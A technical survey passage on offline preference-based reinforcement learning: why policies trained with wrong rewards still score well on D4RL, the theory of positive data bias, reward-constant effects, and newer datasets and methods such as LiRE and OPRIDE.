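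In an episode of 1,000 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 2,000. A penalty of 2,001 for a single step outside the data is therefore enough to outweigh anything a policy could gain by leaving the data. This is also why the wrong reward has so little influence, since it can affect the choice among policies that stay in the data but can't make leaving worthwhile.

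Li and colleagues prove admissibility for several algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, and sketch the argument for one more. The algorithms achieve it in different ways. MOReL, for example, learns models of the environment, and wherever two models fit the data but differ too much, it sends the agent to a state that carries a large penalty and that the agent can't leave. The data don't limit the reward of an action they don't include, so two models that fit the data can always assign that action very different rewards.

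IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer are not on the list. Li and colleagues observed that IQL can sometimes be pessimistic enough in practice, but they have no theorem for it. Most offline preference learning work trains policies with IQL, so for most published scores the reduction to cloning is a better-supported explanation than the survival instinct.

### When staying in the data is enough

A constraint to stay within the data is useful only if the policies that obey it are good. Li and colleagues measure how good they are with what they call positive data bias. They consider a set of possible wrong rewards and, for each one, the policies that approximately solve the constrained problem. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for that set if every such policy has a true return within about ε of the best possible. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, which is infinite when ε is zero.

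Zero reward is the strictest case of this definition. All policies that stay in the data score equally under it, so all of them must be good, while any other reward ranks only some of them first. But an algorithm returns just one policy, and zero rewards don't steer it toward the worst of them, as reversed rewards do. This fits the generally lower scores that ATAC got with reversed rewards.

The main theorem combines the two parts. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data are 1/ε-positively biased, then with high probability

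best true return − true return of the learned policy ≤ ε + a multiple of ι,

where ι shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. For episodes of fixed length, the probability that the policy ever enters a state outside the data is also at most ι. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, the learned policy will therefore rarely become unsafe, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust", because it can succeed with either a correct reward or positively biased data.

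The theorem has several conditions:

- The data must cover everything the best policy does. More precisely, the ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair occurs in the data must have a finite upper limit.
- The wrong rewards must lie between −1 and 1.
- Some policy must be able to stay within the data for the whole episode.
- A tiny violation of the constraint must not allow a large gain in the wrong reward. This always holds for episodes of fixed length, but it can fail for endless ones.

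The proofs of admissibility also assume finite numbers of states and actions, and the analysis doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the right policy by gradient descent. Hopper's states and actions are continuous, and a dataset recorded from random torques contains nothing close to the best policy's behavior. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the result on Hopper random, where ATAC learned to stay upright from recordings of a robot that falls almost at once. The constraint explains why the policy avoided falling, but it doesn't guarantee a high score, and the policy's score was low.

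Li and colleagues prove that the bias exists in three situations.

First, a reward can be wrong only in its values and still rank policies in the same order as the true reward. For example, potential-based shaping adds a bonus when the agent moves to a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves, so the reward still favours the same behaviour.

The second case is when the optimal policy produced the data. A learned policy can stay within such data only by copying the optimal policy, so the bias is infinite for every bounded reward. If the data came from a slightly worse deterministic policy, the learned policy is worse by about the same amount. This explains the high scores on expert datasets.

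The third situation is length bias, where longer recordings are better. It arises when something cuts bad behaviour short, such as a fall, a human supervisor's intervention, or a time limit. If episodes have a fixed maximum length and every recording that reaches it has a return within some margin of the optimum, then ε is no larger than that margin.

A long Hopper episode isn't necessarily a good one, since a robot that only stands still scores about 31. ATAC's score of 94 with zero rewards on Hopper medium therefore can't come from staying upright alone. In the medium recordings, the robot stays up by hopping forward at a fair speed, so a policy that copies this behavior also moves forward. The more varied medium-replay recordings also contain slower ways of staying up, so the bias is weaker there.

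In other cases, the bias is absent:

- *Every recording has the same length.* HalfCheetah and the original Meta-World tasks are like this. In HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, a policy can stay within the recordings at scores from 0 to nearly 100.
- *An expert sometimes makes serious mistakes.* Suppose an expert takes a terrible action 1% of the time and the recordings continue as normal afterwards. A cloned policy also takes it about 1% of the time and does nearly as well as the expert. But the action is in the data, so a policy that takes it every time also satisfies the constraint, and a wrong reward can select that policy.
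- *The recordings favour something the user does not want.* Li and colleagues warn that in this case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. Relabelling the data with a new reward would not easily remove the problem, since the constraint depends on which actions the data contain.

### How a fall becomes a step outside the data

The theory works for Hopper and Walker2d only if falling counts as leaving the data, which it doesn't in the original datasets. They record a fall as an ordinary transition with a flag that ends the episode, and this in effect adds a permanent "fallen" state to the data. A policy could satisfy the constraint by falling over and staying there.

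This is why Li and colleagues deleted the falls for their wrong-reward runs. They removed the whole transition, not just the flag that marks the fall, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of a real next state after a fall. After the deletion, the last state before a fall has no recorded action. A pessimistic algorithm gives that state a low value, which spreads back to the actions that led there. Recordings without a fall also stop, at step 1,000, but a hopping robot passes through similar states repeatedly, so the data still contain actions for a state like the last one.

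This preparation adds information. Zero rewards combined with deleted falls tell a pessimistic algorithm to avoid falling, which is a large part of the Hopper task. Deleting the falls from data with the true reward hardly changed ATAC's average score, but the average hides an important change on Hopper random (ATAC scores with standard errors):

| Dataset | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero, falls deleted | Negative, falls deleted |
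|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 5.6 ± 0.8 | 18.8 ± 4.5 | 22.6 ± 3.8 | 30.5 ± 1.1 |
| Hopper medium | 84.8 ± 1.5 | 88.1 ± 2.0 | 94.0 ± 0.6 | 91.5 ± 0.5 |

On Hopper random, deleting the falls more than tripled the score with the true reward and lengthened the average episode from 79 steps to 567. Most of the zero reward's apparent advantage over the true reward therefore came from deleting the falls, and the remaining 4 points are well within the margin of error. The reversed reward still did better than the true one. It penalises forward speed, so it may have favoured standing still, which is easier to learn from random movements than hopping. On Hopper medium, deleting the falls reduced the zero reward's lead over the true reward from 9 points to 6, so it explains only part of that lead.

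Li and colleagues did not train on wrong rewards with the falls left in the data, but if they had, those rewards would probably not have discouraged falling. After a recorded fall, the future is worth zero. With zero rewards, staying up is also worth zero, so falling is no worse. With reversed rewards, a moving robot loses points at every step, and a fall stops the loss. The good results with reversed rewards on Hopper therefore probably depend on deleting the falls.

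Tasks with a goal need the opposite treatment, since a good policy finishes early and its recordings are short. Ending Meta-World episodes at success solves this because Li and colleagues mark the final state as permanent, so a successful recording counts as endless in the theory. A failed recording stops after 500 steps in a state with no recorded action. With a fixed horizon, a failed recording could still be as long as a successful one, and the bias would disappear. The grid world's rules prevent this by ending an episode one step before the limit if the agent has not reached the key.

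### The constant that comparisons leave open

Learned rewards have a related problem, which arises even when the model predicts every label correctly. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two segments' totals, and a constant k added to every step cancels out if both segments have n steps:

(R(B) + nk) − (R(A) + nk) = R(B) − R(A).

Preference datasets normally use segments of equal length, so the learned value of k depends on the network's initial weights and other details unrelated to the task.

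In an endless task, this is harmless. The constant adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and their order doesn't change. When an episode can end early, a longer episode collects the constant more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for n steps is worth (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 in total:

| Reward per step | Robot falls at step 100 | Robot lasts 1,000 steps | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
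| +1 | 63.4 | 100.0 | Lasting |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −63.4 | −100.0 | Falling |

A reward that is wrong only by a constant can still produce a bad policy. A good Hopper policy earns about 3.4 per step. Subtracting 4 from the true reward at every step gives a new reward that fits every comparison equally well, but the good policy now earns −0.6 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total is about −60 over a full episode, compared with about −38 if the robot falls at step 100, so a policy learner that correctly maximises this reward will make the robot fall.

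The same arithmetic explains why a constant positive reward beat a reward of zero on the Hopper datasets of Shin and colleagues. The positive reward made AWR favour actions after which the episode lasted longer, while with zeros AWR could only imitate the behaviour in the dataset.

Gao and colleagues encountered the problem while developing Hindsight Preference Learning. Policies did much worse on some locomotion tasks unless the last layer of the reward network prevented negative outputs. They used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, for Hopper and Walker2d, and left the output unrestricted on tasks that don't end early. They applied the same rule to their own versions of the Markovian model and Preference Transformer.

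Their tentative explanation is the survival instinct, with negative rewards leading the agent to end the episode by choosing dangerous actions that are not in the data. The table above agrees with the claim that negative rewards lead the agent to end the episode. The claim that it does so through actions outside the data is doubtful, because pessimistic algorithms avoid such actions, and IQL, the algorithm in these experiments, never evaluates them. The recorded falls are a simpler explanation, because they end the negative rewards and weighted imitation can copy the actions that led to them.

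Restricting rewards to non-negative values may have greatly affected the comparison between reward models. On Hopper medium-replay, the Markovian model scored 11.6 in the original experiments by Kim and colleagues and 64.3 in the version with non-negative rewards. Preference Transformer went from 84.5 to 77.4, so the gap shrank from 73 points to 13. The implementations also differ in other details and the runs vary widely, so these results don't isolate the effect of the ReLU. But they are consistent with the idea that the Markovian model ranked the clips adequately and that its original score was very low because of the level of its rewards.

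Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the ReLU builds in an assumption that may not match the true reward. With non-negative rewards, making an episode longer can never lower its return, regardless of the labels. This assumption is sensible for a walking robot, but it comes from the engineer and would be wrong for a task the robot should finish quickly. If the compared segments had different lengths, the labels could provide this information instead of the engineer. For example, if one clip ends in a fall after 60 steps and the other lasts 100, adding a constant k to the reward at every step changes the difference between their totals by 40k, so the label constrains k.

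### Guarantees that depend on the labels

Other theoretical work concerns when the labels alone are enough to find a good policy. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study datasets with one label per trajectory. In the basic version, the label is a number whose average equals the trajectory's total reward, and the rewards of individual steps are hidden.

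The OPAC algorithm alternates between two steps. It first searches for a reward function and a value function that together fit the labels, satisfy the Bellman equation, and rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. After many rounds, it picks one of the resulting policies at random and uses it for the whole episode.

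For episodes of H steps, n trajectories and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the policy's expected return falls short of the best by at most about

H² √(C/n),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Getting within ε of the best return therefore takes about H⁴C/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie also construct problems in which no algorithm can do better, even though the environment is deterministic and the data cover the best policy well. Compared with a dataset that has a reward for every step, the price of having one label per trajectory is an extra factor of H.

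The same approach works when the labels are preferences between two trajectories, with probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Logistic regression then replaces the fit to numerical labels. The bound depends on H, C and n in the same way, apart from constants from the preference model.

C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over every step of the episode and every state-action pair, of the probability that the best policy is there divided by the probability that the behaviour policy is there. If the best policy takes a turn at step 10 in half of its episodes and the behaviour policy takes it in 5%, C is at least 10. If the behaviour policy never takes the turn, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. The data can be poor overall, as long as everything the best policy does appears in them at a reasonable rate.

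Ren and Xie also assume realizability, meaning that the set of reward functions the algorithm can represent includes the true one. The value functions must also be able to represent, at least approximately, the result of one step of the recursion for each reward the algorithm might consider. The preference version of the theorem further assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which scripted teachers do only in the extreme case.

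The bound requires far more data than the published experiments used. For episodes of 100 steps, a C of 2 and a tolerated loss of 10 out of a maximum return of 100, the formula gives 100⁴ × 2 / 10², or two million trajectories, before any constants. Kim and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 human labels per dataset. The formula describes the worst case, and neural networks can generalise between similar states, so this isn't evidence that a few hundred labels are useless. But the theory doesn't explain why so few labels were enough, and on datasets with a strong positive bias, the policy may have depended very little on them.

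Every episode in this analysis lasts exactly H steps, so an arbitrary constant in the reward adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best. The guarantee for preferences therefore doesn't cover episodes that end early because a robot falls, unless the model treats the fallen robot as continuing to collect rewards until step H.

Some judgements of a whole trajectory are much harder to learn from. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, the label records only whether the whole trajectory succeeded, and the goal is that same overall success. Ren and Xie prove that an algorithm may need a number of trajectories proportional to 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even in a deterministic environment with good coverage. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million. The proof concerns success-or-failure labels rather than comparisons, but it gives some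 reason for caution about labellers who reject a clip for a single mistake, because they are not judging summed rewards.

The theorems of Li and colleagues and of Ren and Xie both require the data to cover the best policy, but they differ on the value of additional coverage. When the labels are informative, more varied data can make it possible to learn a better policy, which the learned reward can identify. If the reward is wrong, the added variety can instead lead to a worse policy, as it did on the medium-replay data. Varied data is therefore useful for testing whether a learned reward helps, but it is a poor choice for training without a good reward.

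## Datasets built so that the reward matters

A dataset can make the reward matter in two ways. Its recordings may never show the complete desired behaviour, so a policy can't succeed by imitating them. Or they may mix success and failure so thoroughly that a policy can keep to the recorded behaviour and still fail. Shin and colleagues designed several small tasks of the first kind. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced larger datasets of the second kind, because policies can score well on D4RL even with wrong rewards.

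### Asking for behaviour that no recording shows

In one of the new tasks, the recordings show a ball travelling between random points on a five-by-three grid in an open maze. Shin and colleagues wanted the ball to circle the maze counter-clockwise without stopping. No recorded segment contains a full circle, so the policy has to stitch one together from short stretches that run counter-clockwise. A reward for reaching a goal can't describe this task, because the circling has no end point. The learned reward has to favour moving left along the top of the maze and right along the bottom.

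One of the authors labelled the clips, and the resulting policy circled the maze. Other labels on the same recordings produced policies that traced a "Z" or a digital "2", or stayed near the top. In another task, the ball had to reach a goal in the medium maze without entering a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 comparisons, chosen because reward models disagreed about them, the policy took a longer route around the region.

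Shin and colleagues present the maze results as plots of the ball's path, without scores or a count of violations. They also did not train policies on wrong rewards for any of the new tasks. Still, imitation is unlikely to explain the orbits, because a policy that copied these recordings would wander between random points.

In the CartPole experiment, a cart moves left and right along a track with a pole hinged to it. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random actions, each 200 steps long, and removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. They used preferences to teach three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it counter-clockwise. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, in which the pole balanced or spun as intended while the cart was in view.

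| Behaviour | Random recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing within 24 degrees of upright | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The two spinning tasks serve as controls for each other because a pole can't turn both ways at once. A single policy that ignored the labels could spin in the preferred direction for at most 200 steps across the two tasks. The learned policies did so for 319 steps, so the labels must have changed their behavior. The measure is lenient, though, because it counts only the direction of the spin, while the labeller also preferred fast spinning.

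Balancing has no opposite task, so a rough baseline is AWR trained with zero rewards. This reduces to behaviour cloning, and cloning the recorded random actions would balance the pole for about 23 steps. A constant reward would do no better, because every episode lasts 200 steps and would therefore earn the same total.

### Recordings of robots that were still learning

Choi and colleagues made most of their datasets by training robots online with soft actor-critic and the true reward. For each task, they kept everything recorded in three training runs, from the first random movements onward. On eight Meta-World tasks, they stopped training when the robot arm succeeded about half the time. They checked only every 50,000 steps, so the final success rate ranged from 32% to 78% across tasks. For three robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, they stopped training when the return was about halfway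 to its final level.

They call these datasets medium-replay, like their D4RL counterparts. They also assembled a medium-expert dataset for each of three Meta-World tasks, with 600 trajectories:

- 50 from an expert script for the task
- 50 from the same script with the object and goal in other positions
- 100 from an expert at a different task
- 200 from a random policy
- 200 from a policy that chose between the expert's action and a random one with equal probability at each step

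Choi and colleagues also added random noise to each of these policies.

A scripted teacher compared pairs of 25-step segments. The true reward in Meta-World runs from 0 to 10 per step, and the teacher declared a tie if the two segments' totals differed by less than 12.5, or 0.5 per step. Each reward model received 500 or 1,000 of these labels. Choi and colleagues rescaled the rewards in each dataset to run from 0 to 1, so the arbitrary constant in a learned reward could not affect the policy. They then trained the policies with IQL, using six random seeds and the same settings for every reward.

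In their appendix, Choi and colleagues repeat Li and colleagues' wrong-reward test on every dataset. The next table combines these results with the scores of three reward models on the eight medium-replay tasks. The scores are success rates in percent, with 500 labels. LiRE is the method Choi and colleagues propose.

| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative | Markovian | Preference Transformer | LiRE |
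|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 22.9 | 67.2 |
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 51.5 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 43.1 | 77.5 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 79.1 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 49.1 |
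| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 88.7 | 99.4 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 82.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 86.1 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 74.8 |

Replacing the reward with zeros here lowers the success rate by 76 points on average and by at least 54 points on every task. Results on the other datasets also depend on the reward. On the three medium-expert tasks, policies succeeded 65% to 85% of the time with the true reward and at most 5% of the time with any wrong one. The simulated Walker had a return of 840 with the true reward, 190 with zeros and 29 with the reversed reward.

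Li and colleagues had found that the reward made almost no difference in the same simulator, but their recordings came from scripts that solve the task, so imitation was enough. In the replay data, imitation mostly reproduces the long early period of failure. On sweep, for example, the robot was succeeding 32% of the time when recording stopped, but the policy trained with every reward set to zero almost never succeeded. Training with the true reward raised success to 98%, so the recordings contained enough good behaviour to learn the task.

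Choi and colleagues ran the wrong-reward test only with IQL. With a more pessimistic algorithm, or settings tuned for each reward, wrong rewards might do better on these datasets too, but the improvement would have to be large to close these gaps.

### How well the datasets separate reward models

On box-close, training with the true reward produced a 93% success rate, compared with 10% for the Markovian model and 0.3% for Preference Transformer, which did no better than a reward of zero everywhere. On lever-pull, the transformer reached 82% and the Markovian model 51%. The two models have almost the same average over the eight tasks, so these datasets do not reproduce the clear advantage the transformer had in the original AntMaze experiments. Doubling the number of labels raised the Markovian average to 43.8 and lowered the transformer's to 38.7.

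On sweep-into, a success rate of 25% is not evidence of partial learning, because training with zero rewards also produces 25%. On button-press-topdown, the Markovian model scored slightly lower than training with zero rewards. In both cases, 500 labels gave the policy no measurable benefit, and 1,000 labels hardly changed the scores.

Drawer-open has the opposite problem, because good reward models all score too close to the ceiling to be ranked. All five methods with a reward model scored between 88.7% and 99.5%. An all-zero reward gave 25.7%, so the task can still distinguish a useful reward from a useless one. The two methods that train without a reward model scored much lower, with Inverse Preference Learning at 19.0% and direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO), which fits the policy itself to the preferences, at 35.9%.

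On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE scored 79.1%, compared with 56.3% for the true reward, so the true reward doesn't set an upper limit either. Choi and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from preferences can be more effective for training. If so, the ranking of methods on this task reflects how easily IQL can use a reward as well as how accurate the reward is.

### Ranked lists and a linear score

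LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation) changes both the choice of pairs to label and the formula that connects rewards with labels. The usual procedure compares randomly chosen pairs, so most segments appear in only one comparison, and each label shows which of two segments is better but not by how much. Choi and colleagues recover some of the missing information about how much better by placing segments in a ranked list.

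The list starts with one random segment. To add another, the method compares it with a segment from the middle of the list. If the two tie, they form a group. If the new segment is better, the search continues in the upper half of the list, and if it is worse, in the lower half. In a list of seven groups, the method might compare a new segment with one from group 4, then group 6, then group 5. These three labels determine the new segment's position relative to every segment in the list.

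LiRE starts a new list after every 100 labels. One list holds about 47 segments in nine groups, and every pair of those segments becomes training data. With 500 labels, LiRE therefore trains on about 5,700 pairs drawn from 237 segments, while the usual procedure trains on 500 pairs drawn from 1,000 segments. Longer lists raised the success rate on button-press-topdown, from 67% with five lists of 100 labels to 78% with a single list of 500.

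Each comparison in LiRE depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on the same list at once. LiRE also assumes that preferences are transitive, and even the scripted teacher breaks this assumption. If three segments have true returns of 100, 110 and 120, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first loses to the third because their returns differ by more than the threshold of 12.5. Some of the pairs LiRE derives from a list therefore have the wrong label. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues found that a finer threshold improved LiRE, while a coarse one removed most of its advantage.

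The second change is to the Bradley-Terry formula. LiRE drops the exponentials and uses the summed rewards directly:

P(B over A) = R(B) / (R(A) + R(B)).

The linear formula gives a probability only if every step has a positive reward, so the network's output lies between 0 and 2. Suppose segment C beats B with odds of 2.7 to 1, and B beats A with the same odds. With exponentials, total rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit these odds. With the linear formula, the totals have to be in the ratio 1 to 2.7 to 7.4. If both sets of totals are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B is at 0.5 with exponentials and at 0.27 with the linear formula. Both formulas rank the segments in the same order, but the linear one puts more distance between B and C. Choi and colleagues think this helps the policy learner tell excellent behaviour from good behaviour.

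They tested the two changes separately and also trained some of the reward models for longer. These are the average success rates over the eight tasks with 500 labels:

| Comparisons | Exponential, 300 epochs | Linear, 300 epochs | Exponential, 5,000 epochs | Linear, 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 40.4 | 53.7 | 56.7 | not reported |
| Ranked lists | 45.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 81.0 |

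At 300 epochs, lists alone added 5 points, the linear formula alone added 13, and the two together added 34. Choi and colleagues describe this as a synergy. After 5,000 epochs, however, lists with the exponential formula did as well as the complete method had done after 300, so much of the benefit of the linear formula may be faster learning. (The last average is slightly uncertain, because the paper prints identical figures for the two button tasks.)

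Training time also affects the comparison between lists and separate pairs. If an epoch is one pass through the training data, as is usual, and each update uses 512 pairs, then 300 epochs on 500 separate pairs amount to only 300 updates. The lists produce about eleven times as many pairs, so 300 epochs on them would amount to over 3,000 updates. The model trained on separate pairs scored 56.7 after 5,000 epochs, higher than the 45.9 from lists after 300 epochs. A fair test of the lists would use the same number of updates for both.

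With 5,000 epochs, the Markovian model reached 76% on lever-pull, close to the transformer's 82%, which weakens the contrast on that task as well. On box-close it reached 32%, still far below the true reward.

LiRE's results on the DeepMind Control robots were mixed. On Walker, its return of 822 almost matched the 840 achieved with the true reward. On the humanoid robot, its return was 104, compared with 60 for zero rewards and 251 for the true reward, so it achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement. LiRE also did best in a small experiment with human labels.

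### Use of the datasets in later work

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the eight Meta-World replay datasets. Its method, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model. It then trains the policy against a pessimistic value function, much as ATAC does. A penalty keeps the reward difference this value function implies between two trajectories close to the difference the reward model predicts.

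With 500 labels and five seeds, APPO averaged 53.9%, compared with 49.2% for a new run of the Markovian model. The gap varied widely by task. APPO scored 64% on button-press-topdown-wall, compared with 0.3% for the Markovian model, but 27% on sweep, compared with 87%. The APPO paper's main table does not include LiRE, which averaged 74.8% in its own paper.

The Markovian model's score also depends on the implementation. In the new run, it reached 79% on lever-pull and 29% on box-close, up from 51% and 10% in the experiments of Choi and colleagues. The transformer's advantage on lever-pull shrank to 3 points. On datasets where scores depend strongly on the reward, they also depend on details of how the reward model was trained, so a baseline copied from another paper can be misleading.

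APPO has not been tested with wrong rewards. The zero-reward scores in the earlier table come from IQL and may not hold for APPO, which uses a different kind of pessimism.

Other researchers have not settled on these datasets. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses D4RL locomotion, along with Meta-World recordings from a different source. For *OPRIDE* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues made their own Meta-World datasets of 1,000 trajectories each. In each dataset, 50 trajectories came from a noisy version of a script that solves the task. For the other 950, a random action replaced the script's action 80% of the time.

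OPRIDE is designed to learn from about ten labels. It trains several reward models and a value function for each, then requests a preference label for the pair of trajectories on which two value functions disagree most. For example, if one function values trajectories A and B at 10 and 4 and another values them at 5 and 9, the first puts A ahead by 6 and the second puts B ahead by 4, a disagreement of 10. Selecting pairs by value directs the labels towards differences that could change the policy, whereas a disagreement about rewards may concern behaviour that no good policy would choose. During policy training, OPRIDE also uses a lower discount factor for transitions whose estimated values are most uncertain, which limits the influence of later rewards.

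OPRIDE had a higher average score on ten tasks than OPRL and Preference Transformer when each method received ten labels. Yang, Hu and colleagues also tested wrong rewards on seven tasks. The table compares those results with their scores for the three preference methods. The scores are normalized returns, which give credit for partial progress.

| Task | Zero | Random | Negative | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
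|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

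Preference Transformer scored below the all-zero reward on six of the seven tasks, so with this few labels, a learned reward can apparently be worse than none. On push, OPRIDE appears to more than triple Preference Transformer's score, but it beats the all-zero reward by less than 2 points. The evidence for OPRIDE is much stronger on coffee-push and sweep, where it scores about 50 points higher than every wrong reward.

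Yang, Hu and colleagues credit OPRIDE's lead over wrong rewards to the difficulty of their data, since the noisy script produced only 5% of the trajectories. That explanation doesn't fit push, hammer or soccer, where at least one wrong reward came within 5 points of OPRIDE. It's also unclear why IQL with zero rewards scored 57.5 on push. It should behave much like behaviour cloning, which scored 1.2 on that task in another of the paper's tables. The two runs may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

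*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses only D4RL, with human labels from crowdworkers. Its method, DTR, addresses errors that arise when a policy joins pieces of different recordings. In the paper's example, the recorded routes from state 1 are 1–3–5, with a true return of 4, and 1–4–6, with a return of 2. Another recording goes from state 4 to state 5, so a policy could also take the unrecorded route 1–4–5, which is worth 3. Suppose a reward model overestimates the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 5 and values this route at 4.5. The model can still correctly rank the recorded routes in all four of the example's labels, but an algorithm that maximizes estimated value will choose 1–4–5 over the better route, 1–3–5.

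DTR starts from a Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded trajectories with high estimated returns and so tends to choose 1–3–5. As training proceeds, DTR gives more weight to estimated Q-values, which allows some stitching. It also trains several reward models and averages their rewards, first rescaling each model's rewards because they differed too little from step to step.

DTR averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. More than half of that lead comes from Hopper medium, where DTR scored 90.7 and the earlier method 61.9. Tu and colleagues give no wrong-reward scores in their main results. With every reward set to zero and the falls deleted, ATAC scored slightly higher on Hopper medium than DTR did. A better policy algorithm could therefore account for much of DTR's gain there.

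## Studies with human labels and human judges

A scripted teacher labels each pair of trajectory segments by comparing their total benchmark reward, so a model fitted to those labels can at best recover a reward function that someone has already written. People may want things that function leaves out, such as a natural gait, and they also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Testing whether a method can handle these differences requires human labels.

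Most studies with human labels still use the benchmark's reward to score the finished policy, which limits what they can show. If a labeller prefers a slower, steadier Hopper and the policy learns to hop that way, the policy's score goes down. Kim and colleagues justify this scoring on the grounds that their labellers were experts in robotics and reinforcement learning.

### Where people and scripts disagree

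The experts were Kim and colleagues themselves, who expected crowdworkers' labels to be noisy and thought that training people to label better would take a lot of effort. Their written instructions started from the benchmark's goals, which for Hopper and Walker2d are to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy. They then added rules about how the robot moves. A Hopper that lands unsteadily ranks lower even if it travels farther, and so does a Walker2d that slips or walks on one leg. An AntMaze robot that has fallen or is heading the wrong way ranks lower even if it is closer to the goal.

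Kim and colleagues compared their human labels with the script's and found that disagreement was "quite high" on all tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the script chose the robot nearer the goal even though it had flipped over, while the human labeller chose the other. But the paper describes an AntMaze reward that is zero except near the goal. Adding up that reward would produce a tie for most pairs, so the script in this example must have measured distance in some way. Some of the disagreement on AntMaze may therefore come from how the script was written.

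They also report that the two simpler reward models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones. The next table shows the change in points from scripted to human labels for each dataset.

| Dataset | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium-play | −34 | −3 | +4 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | +15 | −47 | −3 |
| AntMaze large-play | +3 | +3 | +19 |
| AntMaze large-diverse | −10 | −12 | −25 |
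| Hopper medium-replay | −51 | −14 | −10 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −22 | −47 | +30 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | +6 | +3 | −6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A gain on one large maze offset a loss on the other, so the transformer's AntMaze average hardly changed. The Markovian model's drop in locomotion score came entirely from Hopper. Later implementations of that model scored more than 50 points higher on Hopper medium-replay with the same human labels, so the 51-point drop is weak evidence that Markovian models can't learn from human labels.

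An, Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023). When they trained policies with CQL on Preference Transformer's rewards, average performance was much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. With IQL, the two kinds of label gave similar results. They concluded that human and scripted labels are not interchangeable. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of changing the labels depends on the reward model and the policy algorithm.

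### Labels from a crowd

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected human labels on a much larger scale. They paid about 100 people with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips from 30 tasks, with 2,000 pairs for nearly every task. Each worker received a task description, rules for judging and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in some pairs that experts had labelled, and discarded work that did not match the expert labels well enough.

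To test this procedure, experts labeled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Workers who saw only the task description were the least accurate. Adding the examples and then the filter raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

However, this figure mainly shows that the workers followed instructions. For the left turn, they had to prefer a car that reached the end point, then one that avoided colliding or leaving the road, then the faster one. They could call a tie if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. A program could apply these rules almost unchanged, and the filter removed workers who judged differently. The labels therefore contain ordinary human error but reflect little of the variation in what people want.

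The next table shows average normalized scores for policies that Yuan, Hao and colleagues trained with IQL, using three seeds. In the hand tasks, a simulated hand must turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail.

| Domain | True reward | Markovian, script | Markovian, crowd | Transformer, script | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
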